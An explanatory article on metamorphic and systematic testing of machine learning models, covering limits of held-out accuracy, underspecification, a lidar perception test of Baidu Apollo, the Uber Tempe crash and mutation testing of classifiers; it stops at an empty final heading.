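# Metamorphic and Systematic Testing of Machine Learning Models in Safety-Critical Use

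## What testing a learned model means, and what a held-out score leaves out

Systematic testing of a machine learning model means deliberately choosing inputs and checking what the model does with them before anyone relies on it. The inputs may come from written requirements, known hazards, or relations that must hold between outputs. Metamorphic testing uses such relations. The tester alters an input in a stated way, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs, without needing to know the correct output for either. Researchers proposed the method for ordinary software in 1998, and others have since applied it to models that detect obstacles, steer cars and answer medical questions.

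A learned model gets its behaviour from training, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that programmers write. To make a pedestrian detector, a team collects road images, pays people to mark the pedestrians in them, and runs a training program that adjusts millions of numbers, called parameters, until the output agrees with the marks on most images. No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and engineers can rarely work out the model's rule from its parameters.

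### How developers score a model

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes the usual division of the data. Developers use training data to fit the model's parameters and validation data to choose settings such as the size of the network. They keep test data out of both steps, and the share of test examples that the finished model gets right is its held-out accuracy.

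The survey keeps this score apart from the quantity that people actually care about. Write h(x) for the model's output on input x, c(x) for the true answer, and D for the distribution of future inputs. The model's correctness is then a probability:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Nobody can compute E(h), because the future inputs do not exist yet. Held-out accuracy estimates it as the fraction of m labelled test inputs for which the model's output is correct. This estimate approaches E(h) as m grows, provided the test inputs are a random sample from D. In practice, a team usually shuffles one collected data set and splits it, so the test sample represents the places, seasons and cameras of that collection.

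In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat the held-out score as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract is useful because a model that had merely memorised its training images would fail it. But it covers only average performance on inputs like those collected.

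### An average can hide a group

A held-out set of 10,000 images might include 100 that show wheelchair users at night. A detector that misclassifies all 100 and classifies the rest correctly would still have a held-out accuracy of 99%.

A larger test set of the same kind would not help. The standard error of the 99% score is already only about 0.1 percentage points. A set of 100,000 images would contain about 1,000 wheelchair users at night and give 99% again. Choosing between models by this score can make matters worse. A detector that classifies every wheelchair user correctly but makes 150 errors on the remaining images would be rejected because it scores 98.5%.

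Other summary scores have the same weakness. AUROC, common in medicine, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. It averages over pairs of cases, and a small group accounts for few of them, so poor ranking in that group can have little effect on the score.

The remedy is to report results by slice, meaning a defined subset of inputs such as wheelchair users at night. Someone must first think of the slice and label its members, and the slice must be large enough to measure. In a skin-condition test set that D'Amour and colleagues examined, 109 of about 4,000 images showed one of the darker skin types, too few for a reliable figure.

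### What a clean test shows about rare errors

Suppose a model errs on each input with probability p, and a tester runs n independent inputs and sees no error. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without an error, the error rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and credited the formula to Hanley. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 trials without an error bound the rate below 0.10, 299 below 0.01, and 2,995 below 0.001.

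After 10,000 test images without an error, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.0003 errors per image. A vehicle camera that delivers 10 frames a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so a perfect score on the 10,000 test images is compatible with up to about 11 errors an hour (36,000 × 0.0003 = 10.8). The true rate may be zero, but the test result cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one error an hour requires 108,000 error-free images, and lowering it to one error in 10,000 hours requires over a billion.

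Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study by Butler and Finelli, starts from a required failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. At 10 inputs a second, that allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. An engineer testing one copy in real time would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. The wait would fall to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

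All of this assumes independent inputs, and video frames are not independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames at 10 a second cover less than 17 minutes, probably on one stretch of road in one kind of weather. They carry much less information than 10,000 separate scenes, so the ceiling should be higher than 3/n. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, gives a physical reason for the dependence between frames. If the reflective surface of an oncoming car makes a detector misjudge the car's position, the same error continues from frame to frame.

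Dependence also changes what an error count means. Eleven isolated missed frames over an hour may do no harm, since tracking software can bridge a gap of a tenth of a second, but with eleven in a row, a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres without a detection. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection. Once that share passed roughly 75%, raising it further made no difference to the collision rate. These results come from one simulated set-up, but they suggest that errors per frame is the wrong unit for this hazard.

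### Equal scores, different models

The third limit concerns models with equally good held-out scores. A training process is underspecified if it can return many different models of this kind. D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of an epidemic. In the first weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The pair β = 0.3, D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.45, D = 4. In the standard epidemic equations, however, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to about 12%. In the study's own simulations, two sets of values that fit the early data equally well gave predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

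The same team found a similar effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

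All the copies share the fall from 76% to 20%, which is a familiar kind of fragility. Underspecification shows up in the wider spread of their scores on pixelated images. The study found no clear correlation between these scores and the ordinary ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would have learned almost nothing about how it handles pixelation. The size of the spread depends on how the images are changed. When the researchers altered brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

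The medical results from 2020 are more modest. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in AUROC on photographs from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set. Sampling noise was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007), although the new camera supplied only 287 images. For ten copies of a skin-condition model, the extra variation looked systematic in one skin type, but noise could explain it in the other three types examined.

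In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical imaging networks in groups of 50. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy within a group, except for two networks. Even so, the share of images whose diagnosis depended on which network was used ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell dataset to 50% in one breast-ultrasound dataset. Hospitals normally install one network, but Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several and referring cases of disagreement to a doctor. This catches arbitrary diagnoses but misses any error that all the networks make together.

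Seed variation also weakens published comparisons between models. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated medical imaging studies in which the seed alone moved scores by about one percentage point. In these simulations, a one-point lead was very likely to be false whatever the size of the test set, and a lead had to exceed three points to be trustworthy. They estimated the seed variation from data sets of a few hundred images and expect it to be smaller on larger ones.

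Testers should test the exact trained model that will be deployed, because a pass does not show that a retrained version would also pass. They also need tests that use inputs on which models with equal held-out scores can behave differently, which D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests. These may compare performance across subsets of the data, measure accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change single inputs and observe the output. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) has since formalised the smallest stress test needed to decide between two candidate models.

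### The oracle problem

Any test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. People often write a program because they do not know the answer, so an oracle may not exist. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Elaine Weyuker, 1982) describes programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle is impractical to use.

Testers check a learned model's outputs against labels, which serve as the oracle. They have no oracle for inputs outside the labelled data, which are the ones they most want to test. A car fleet can record millions of new frames in a week, far more than anyone will pay to label. In other tasks the label itself is in doubt, because experts disagree or several answers would be acceptable.

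Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers usually set aside tests that a program passes, although these still contain useful information. They proposed using passed tests to derive new ones. One of their examples is a program that searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25, even though it has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many when it moves to the upper half of the list. A tester can derive two more tests from this result. The neighbours of 25 are 18 and 40, so searches for them must return positions 5 and 7. The faulty program reports that neither number is in the list.

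A second example has no practical oracle. A program reports that the shortest route from x to y has length p, but the network is too large to check this by hand. If every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest route from y to x must also have length p. If the reported route passes through a point v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to p. A mismatch in either check reveals an error, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance.

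### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a statement of how outputs must relate when inputs change in a stated way. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey with T. Y. Chen among its authors, define it formally. Let the system compute a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. A metamorphic relation R is then a subset of Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n at least 2, and it expresses a necessary property of the intended function:

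R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

The first k inputs are source tests. The tester builds the rest, called follow-up tests, from the source tests and, if necessary, their outputs. In each run, the tester obtains source inputs, transforms them, executes the system on the whole group, and checks the relation. The violation rate is the share of source and follow-up pairs that break the relation.

The textbook example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester who doesn't know the precise sine of 1.234 can still run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, about 1.9076, and check that the results match, allowing for rounding. A program that treats radians as degrees returns roughly 0.0215 and 0.0333, so the comparison exposes the error.

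That relation is an invariance, meaning that the output must stay the same when the input changes. In machine learning, a typical invariance relation requires that slightly brightening a photograph not change its label. A directional relation requires the output to change in a known way, or forbids it from moving in the wrong direction. For example, the sine of x rises with x between 0 and π/2, so a larger input in that range must give a larger output. Adding a price limit to a hotel search must return a subset of the earlier results, and a model of house prices should not lower its estimate when a house gains floor space and all else stays equal.

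Testers need both kinds of relation, because invariance alone is easy to satisfy. A program that returns zero for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, and so does one that returns twice the true sine. The rising relation catches the first program but not the second. Each relation is only a necessary condition for correctness, so a model can satisfy many of them and still be wrong. In a related technique, a second program, called a program checker, verifies the first program's output. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a checker's rejection proves an error but its acceptance does not prove correctness.

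A violation shows that something is wrong only if the relation is valid. Mathematics guarantees validity for the sine function, but a person has to judge it for photographs and sentences. Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn gives a 9, so a classifier should change its answer. If a street scene is blurred enough, nobody could find a pedestrian in it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier that should assign the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". This relation works for their three labels, positive, neutral and negative, but would fail for a system that rates sentiment from 1 to 10, which should score "excellent" higher. Zhang and colleagues list false alarms as prevalent in machine learning testing and rare in traditional testing, and attribute the difference to the lack of reliable oracles.

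A learned model is an approximation and will sometimes break even a valid relation, so violations need careful interpretation. Suppose a classifier breaks a valid invariance relation on 8% of pairs. Each broken pair contains at least one wrong output, so the model errs on at least 4% of the source and follow-up inputs combined. Finding this lower bound requires no labels. The true error rate may be far higher, because a pair passes the test if the model gives the same wrong answer to both inputs. But a model that errs on 5% of both kinds of input can break up to 10% of pairs without revealing anything its held-out accuracy hadn't already implied. The important question is whether the follow-up inputs cause more errors than the source inputs did, and what kind of errors they cause.

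### Other ways of choosing tests

Requirement-based testing starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is specified to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. Testers divide the domain into slices, set a required performance for each and collect enough labelled examples to test each one. This is laborious, but it measures performance on each slice, which can't be seen from an overall average.

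When a second system does the same job, testers can compare the two systems' outputs and inspect the inputs on which they disagree. The second system may be an older product, a separately trained model, or an exact calculation too slow for daily use. This comparison misses errors that both systems share.

In a search for failures, a program chooses the inputs. It varies the weather, the position of a pedestrian or the pixels of an image, and keeps the changes that make the model behave worse. Some tools also use neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, to guide the search. Search is effective at finding failures but is a poor way to estimate how common they are, because it does not sample inputs in the proportions found in real use.

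Formal verification proves properties of a model instead of testing them on examples. A typical property is that h(x′) = h(x) for every input x′ within a distance δ of x, which amounts to checking an invariance relation on all possible follow-up inputs at once. Zhang and colleagues note that verification usually requires access to the model's internals and scales poorly, whereas testing scales but is never complete.

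### Bugs in code and faults learned from data

The faulty search program has a bug in the ordinary sense. One line adds 2 where it should add 1, and correcting that line fixes the program. Machine learning software has bugs like this too, in the training program and the libraries it calls.

A model can have a learned fault even when every line of code does what its author intended, because it can learn the wrong function from its training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Such a shortcut raises the score on held-out images from the same clinics, where ink is associated with cancer, but it fails on lesions that no doctor has marked.

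A metamorphic test can expose either problem, and although a violation alone does not show which one it is, the origin of the relation gives a clue. Some relations follow from the learning algorithm and must hold whatever the data, so a violation points to the code. Researchers measure how well such relations detect bugs by planting bugs in copies of a program, called mutants. When a relation comes from the task, such as the one about brightness, a violation usually points to what the model has learned.

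Unlike a bug in conventional software, a learned fault cannot be fixed by correcting a line of code. Developers have to change the data, the training objective or the permitted use, and retraining produces a new model with its own faults. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced one network design with a larger version, average accuracy on chest X-rays fell only from 83.0% to 82.8%, but 5.2% of the X-rays changed from cases on which all 50 copies agreed to cases on which they did not, or the reverse.

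## A metamorphic test of Baidu's lidar obstacle detector

Zhou and Sun tested the obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They added a few random points outside the road to recorded lidar data and found that Apollo sometimes reported fewer obstacles on the road than before. They told Baidu in March 2018, eight days before a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In their 2019 paper, they argued that the crash had shown conventional testing to be inadequate.

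A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates the distance to a surface from the time each reflection takes to return. Baidu's engineers used a Velodyne HDL-64E, which sits on the car's roof and scans the full circle around it, up to 120 metres away. It produces over a million points a second, each with a position and an intensity (the strength of the reflection). Each recorded frame normally contained more than 100,000 points.

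### From points to obstacles

Apollo's lidar software has five stages, and Zhou and Sun tested the first three. Apollo's specification for this part of the software, *3D Obstacle Perception*, explains how each stage works.

The first stage is a map filter. A detailed map marks the region of interest, meaning the road surfaces and junctions where the car can drive. The filter divides the surroundings into 25-centimetre cells and looks up each lidar point's cell to separate points inside the region from background such as buildings and trees.

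The second stage uses a convolutional neural network, which computes its output for each part of an image from the values around it. The software first turns the frame into a bird's-eye image of 512 by 512 cells that reaches 60 metres from the sensor. For each cell it calculates eight numbers, including the greatest height of any point, the number of points and whether the cell is empty. The network uses these numbers to estimate whether the cell belongs to an obstacle, where the obstacle's centre lies, how tall it is and what type it is. The software then groups cells that share a centre and discards any group with a confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three points.

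The third stage, a box builder, fits a box around each remaining group. The last two stages follow obstacles from frame to frame and smooth out changes in their type. Zhou and Sun left these two stages out of their test, along with Apollo's radar and the step that combines radar with lidar.

### The relation and the results

They derived their relation from Baidu's description of the map filter. Let A be a frame, and let A′ be the same frame with a small number of extra points scattered at random outside the region of interest. Let O and O′ be the sets of obstacles that the software reports inside the region for A and A′. Then

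O ⊆ O′.

Every obstacle detected in the original frame must still be detected after the change. As an extreme example, Zhou and Sun wrote that a small insect 100 metres away should not interfere with the detection of a pedestrian in front of the car. The relation allows new obstacles to appear, although a perfect filter would prevent this.

The source frames came from a public demonstration file that Baidu recorded on 6 September 2017. In each of three experiments, Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random, ran the detector on them, added points to each frame and ran it again. They gave each new point a random intensity and a random height between the lowest and highest points in the frame. The detector found fewer obstacles on the second run in 27 of the 1,000 frames with 10 added points, 121 with 100 and 335 with 1,000. In one frame, adding 10 points made the detector miss a pedestrian it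 had found before, and in another, adding 1,000 points made it miss three cars.

Because the test only compares outputs, nobody had to label the cars and pedestrians in 3,000 point clouds of more than 100,000 points each. The relation also makes fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random inputs, more useful. Fuzzing normally reveals only crashes and hangs, but with the relation it can also reveal errors such as a missed pedestrian.

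To simplify implementation, Zhou and Sun checked only whether the number of obstacles had fallen, which is a weaker check than the stated relation. If the detector loses a pedestrian and reports a non-existent cyclist in the same frame, the count stays the same and the pair passes. The three violation rates are therefore lower bounds on how often the detector broke the full relation.

A lower count may mean that the detector missed a real obstacle, merged two neighbouring cars into one box, or lost a false detection from the original frame when the extra points were added. In each case the pair contains an error, so the error rate in the 1,000-point experiment is about 17% or more. Counts fell for all four of Apollo's types (cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects), but the results by type are harder to interpret because the pedestrian count also falls when the software relabels a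 pedestrian as unknown.

Neither Zhou and Sun nor Apollo's specification gives the detector's accuracy on held-out data. A score on ordinary recorded frames would have counted a missed pedestrian as an error, but would not have shown that a few lidar points beside the road could determine whether the detector found her.

### Could the detector simply vary from run to run?

Some software gives slightly different answers when it processes the same input twice. One could control for this by running each unaltered frame twice and counting how often the second run finds fewer obstacles. Zhou and Sun reported no such control. They ran the software 6,000 times, once on each of the 3,000 source frames and once on each of the 3,000 altered ones, so none of these runs was a repeat.

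*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) ran the complete Apollo driving system in a simulator and reported that identical settings often produced different results, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic. Three stages applied to a stored frame may vary much less, though.

Run-to-run variation should affect all three experiments about equally, so it probably accounts for little more than the 2.7% violation rate seen with 10 added points. With 1,000 added points the rate was 33.5%, and the added points are the obvious cause of the remaining 30 or so percentage points.

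The 10-point result is less certain. If each added point had the same independent chance of removing an obstacle, a rate of 2.7% at 10 points would imply about 24% at 100 and over 90% at 1,000. The observed rates, 12.1% and 33.5%, are much lower. This may be because only some frames contain obstacles that the detector can easily lose, but run-to-run variation would also produce this pattern by inflating the 2.7% figure.

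All 1,000 frames also came from one file, so they are not independent scenes, and the rates may differ in other places or weather. It is unclear how closely the tested network matched the one in Baidu's cars. Zhou and Sun described Apollo as the onboard software of Baidu's vehicles, but the specification describes the network supplied with it as a sample for experiments only.

### Are the added points realistic?

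Zhou and Sun suggested that the extra points could represent particles in the air or sensor noise. At the lowest setting, the number of points is plausible. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) cites a lidar manual's rate of one false point in 10,000, or about 10 in a frame of 100,000. By this measure, the higher settings have 10 and 100 times the normal noise. So the most realistic setting is also the one where run-to-run variation could explain the result.

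The positions of the points are less realistic. A laser pulse normally stops at the first solid surface, but a randomly placed point can lie behind a wall. Dust and spray tend to form clouds, often over the road, where the metamorphic relation does not apply. A particle may also block the pulse, so that its point replaces one further away, whereas Zhou and Sun only added points.

Pham and colleagues tested five lidar detectors, including Apollo's, on recordings from KITTI, a public driving data set. They based their changes to the recordings on sensor manuals and earlier measurements. In one test, they moved points by less than two centimetres, although the manual for the Velodyne HDL-64E allows errors of five. These shifts changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%, and larger, more targeted changes altered it by up to 23.5%. Either change could be an increase or a decrease.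 The study does not replicate Zhou and Sun's result, because none of the changes added points outside the road, but it shows that lidar detectors can be sensitive to errors that a working sensor makes.

### Why could filtered points affect the result?

If the map filter removed every point outside the region, the added points would not reach the network or change its output. Apollo's specification suggests how they might still affect it. The main text describes the network as receiving only the points inside the region, but the table of settings includes an option, "use_full_cloud", which is on by default. With this option on, the software calculates the eight numbers for each cell from all the points in the original frame, including those outside the region.

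A single stray point could then change the network's input noticeably. In an empty cell, it would mark the cell as occupied and give it a height and intensity. In an occupied cell, a point high in the air would raise the maximum height. The network also shrinks the image in several steps to take in wider surroundings, so a change beside the road can affect its estimate for a cell on the road. If an obstacle's confidence is only just above 0.1, a small change is enough to remove it.

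The same settings undermine the insect example. The network's image reaches only 60 metres from the sensor, so a point 100 metres away would fall outside it and have no effect. The points that caused the violations were probably closer.

This explanation is unconfirmed because the specification is undated and Zhou and Sun did not report how they set the option. Testers could check it by repeating the experiment with the option off, which should reduce violations to the level of run-to-run variation if the explanation is correct. In that case, the filter worked as configured, and the fault lies in what the network learned from its training data.

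### Baidu's reply

Zhou and Sun submitted their report on 10 March 2018 as issue 3341 on Apollo's public GitHub page. The perception team replied on 19 March that "it might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the models with data augmentation, which means training them further on altered copies of existing data. Zhou and Sun took this as confirmation of the error. The team accepted that the behaviour was possible, but the quoted reply gives no cause or estimate of how often it happens.

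Augmenting the training data is a reasonable way to fix a learned fault. If Baidu already has labels for a frame, it can add random points outside the road and keep the same labels, so the new training examples need almost no extra work. Pham and colleagues found that retraining on their own altered data could make detectors more robust. But a network trained on evenly scattered points may still fail when spray forms a dense cloud. Testers would also have to repeat the test on the retrained network with new frames.

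Switching off "use_full_cloud" would be more direct, since points outside the region could no longer reach the network. But the network would also lose information about the surroundings. It would probably need retraining and might detect some obstacles less well.

The experiment also does not show how dangerous the fault was. Zhou and Sun tested separate frames without the tracking stage, so they could not tell whether an obstacle would disappear for a tenth of a second or for several seconds. In the car-following simulations described earlier, the length of such gaps strongly affected collisions.

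### The crash in Tempe

Zhou and Sun noted that the Uber car carried the same type of lidar as Baidu's cars. They concluded from their Apollo results that driving software could misinterpret lidar data so badly that it failed to detect a pedestrian. They acknowledged that they had no access to Uber's software.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, later obtained Uber's records. On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. According to the board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and its lidar 5.2 seconds before. The system tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor failure.

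It never classified her as a pedestrian, however. The label changed several times between vehicle and unknown object, and then to bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. After each change, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

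The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, adds that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software recognised the emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The safety operator had been looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

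The car had detected the woman early enough to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the collision point and travelling at about 20 metres a second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. Uber later replayed the sensor data through a newer version of the software, which kept an object's history when its label changed. The company told investigators that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version included other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

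The link Zhou and Sun drew therefore does not explain the crash. Their test made obstacles disappear from the output of Baidu's detector, whereas Uber's software detected the pedestrian but misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path. Both systems misinterpreted sensor data, but that similarity is too broad for one case to be evidence about the other.

A metamorphic test with a different relation might still have exposed Uber's fault. A tester could hold an object's measured positions fixed, change only its label halfway across the road, and require the software to keep predicting that it will cross. Another relation could compare the same crossing with and without a marked crosswalk.

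### Later tests of lidar, cameras and shared data

Researchers have since tried other changes to lidar data. *LiRTest*, an automated testing tool, applies geometric transformations and simulated weather to point clouds. *ADPerf* alters point clouds to slow Apollo's perception software, because a car may make a worse decision if it detects an obstacle late. Comparing obstacle counts, as Zhou and Sun did, would not reveal such a delay.

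Apollo's camera software has shown similar instability. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, changed the brightness of selected parts of road images and found inconsistent obstacle detection. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, explains that the relations assume that if a change in brightness around an obstacle makes the detector miss it, extending the altered area closer to the obstacle should not make the detector find it again. This seems reasonable, but no specification requires it, so a violation is weaker evidence of a fault than one in the lidar test. Zhang also applied metamorphic testing to driving simulators and found serious bugs in two of them. Testers who see odd behaviour in simulation therefore need to check whether the simulator caused it.

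*Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses relations in sequence, comparing one altered scene with another, such as light rain with heavier rain, or a red car ahead with one of a different colour. The paper defines 75 such relations and applies them to three networks that steer from camera images. For one network, the average violation rate was 37.8% at the strictest threshold for a steering difference and 0.4% at a threshold 20 times higher. Zhou and Sun's test does not depend on such a threshold because it checks whether the number of obstacles falls.

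Some newer tests involve several vehicles that share what they detect, so one car may act on another's faulty data. *META²V2V* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the shared data in four ways and checked two kinds of relation. Under the soundness relations, a vehicle should perform better with perfect information than with disturbed information. Under the robustness relations, disturbed information should not make its performance much worse. A search program found about 8.3 times as many soundness violations and 2.3 times as many robustness violations as random testing did. These figures measure how well the search works, not how often shared data would mislead cars on real roads. The soundness violations are also hard to interpret, since a car that drives better with bad data may be misusing good data or may just have been lucky in that run.

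## Deliberately planted bugs in classifier code

Nobody established whether Apollo's missed obstacles came from a bug in the code or from something the network had learned. Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by planting bugs in the code themselves. They can then count how many a set of metamorphic relations detects and how many an accuracy score would have revealed.

Software engineers call this mutation analysis and have used it since the 1970s to judge how good a set of tests is. A tool generates the mutants by making one small change in each copy of the program, such as a plus to a minus. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered copy. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) gives the usual measure:

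mutation score = killed mutants / non-equivalent mutants.

An equivalent mutant always produces the same output as the original, so no test can kill it. Changing x > 0 to x ≥ 0, for example, makes no difference if x is never zero. No tool can detect every equivalent mutant, so researchers have to judge which ones to leave out, and their choices affect the mutation score.

### Relations for classifiers

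Most metamorphic relations for classifier code apply to both training and prediction, so the tester makes matching changes to the training data and the query (the input to classify), then reruns the whole program.

Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, defined 11 such relations. They applied them to two classifiers in Weka, an open-source machine learning package. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to the query and returns their most common class. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how likely each feature value is within each class, treats the features as independent, and returns the most probable class. Six of the relations show the range:

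| Change | Required answer | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the features in all the data | Same class | Any k | Yes |
| Multiply all values by one constant and add another | Same class | Any k | Yes |
| Add a feature with the same value everywhere | Same class | Any k | Yes |
| Duplicate the training examples of the predicted class | Same class | Any k | Yes |
| Exchange the names of the classes | Same class under its new name | k = 1 only | Yes |
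| Remove one of the other classes | Same class | k = 1 only | Yes |

The last two rows show why each relation needs a proof for the algorithm being tested. Suppose k = 7 and the neighbours are three examples of class A, two of B and two of C, so the answer is A. The tester removes class B, and the next two nearest examples belong to C. C now wins four to three, although the program is correct. With k = 1, the nearest example stays nearest, so the answer cannot change. Renaming the classes can also change how a program breaks a tie.

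Multiplying every value by 10 multiplies every distance by 10, so it does not change the order of the neighbours. A different example may become the closest if only one feature is multiplied by 10, unless the program first puts all features on a common scale.

### A bug that reordering exposes

Suppose a nearest-neighbour program with k = 1 has a bug that makes it ignore the last feature. Its input is two training examples and one query, each with two features. The tester runs the program once on the original data and once with the two features swapped in both examples and the query.

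| | Original order | Features swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Example of class 1 | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Example of class 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Query | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Faulty distance to class 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Faulty distance to class 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Answer | Class 1 | Class 0 |

A correct program would calculate distances of about 5.02 and 1.5 in both runs and return class 0 each time. The faulty program's answer changes between runs, which exposes the bug even if the tester doesn't know the correct label. A query at (1.9, 0) would not have exposed it, because the faulty program returns class 0 in both orders.

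One of the Weka mutants had nearly the opposite bug. The original code adds the squared difference for each feature to a running total. The mutant overwrites the total each time, so only the last feature counts. Reordering the features exposed the bug on 7.67% of input pairs. Adding a constant feature exposed it on 27%, because the new feature became the only one that counted. On simulated data with well-separated classes, the mutant still classified more than 98% of examples correctly.

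### Proof for a support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary. Let xᵢ be training example i and let yᵢ be its class, written as +1 or −1. Training finds a weight αᵢ for each example by minimising

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ,

subject to Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C, where C is a fixed setting. The score of a query x is

D(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

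where b is a constant that training also sets. The program answers +1 if D(x) is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

The features enter these formulas only through the kernel K, a function that compares two examples. The linear kernel, K(x, z) = x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ, adds the products of matching features. The RBF kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−γ[(x₁ − z₁)² + … + (xₙ − zₙ)²]), adds their squared differences and uses a fixed setting γ. Reordering the features of x and z in the same way only reorders the terms of the sum, so K keeps its value for every pair of examples. The training problem therefore contains the same numbers and has the same solution, and D(x) is unchanged.

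Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, gave this proof and three more. Reordering the training examples does not change the result because it only changes the order of the terms and constraints. Adding a constant to every feature does not affect the RBF kernel because the constant cancels in each difference. With the linear kernel, the score must change by the same amount from x to 2x as from 2x to 3x. A tester can check this on a trained model without retraining it. Dwarakanath and colleagues required scores to match to within one millionth, to allow for rounding.

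### How many mutants did the relations kill?

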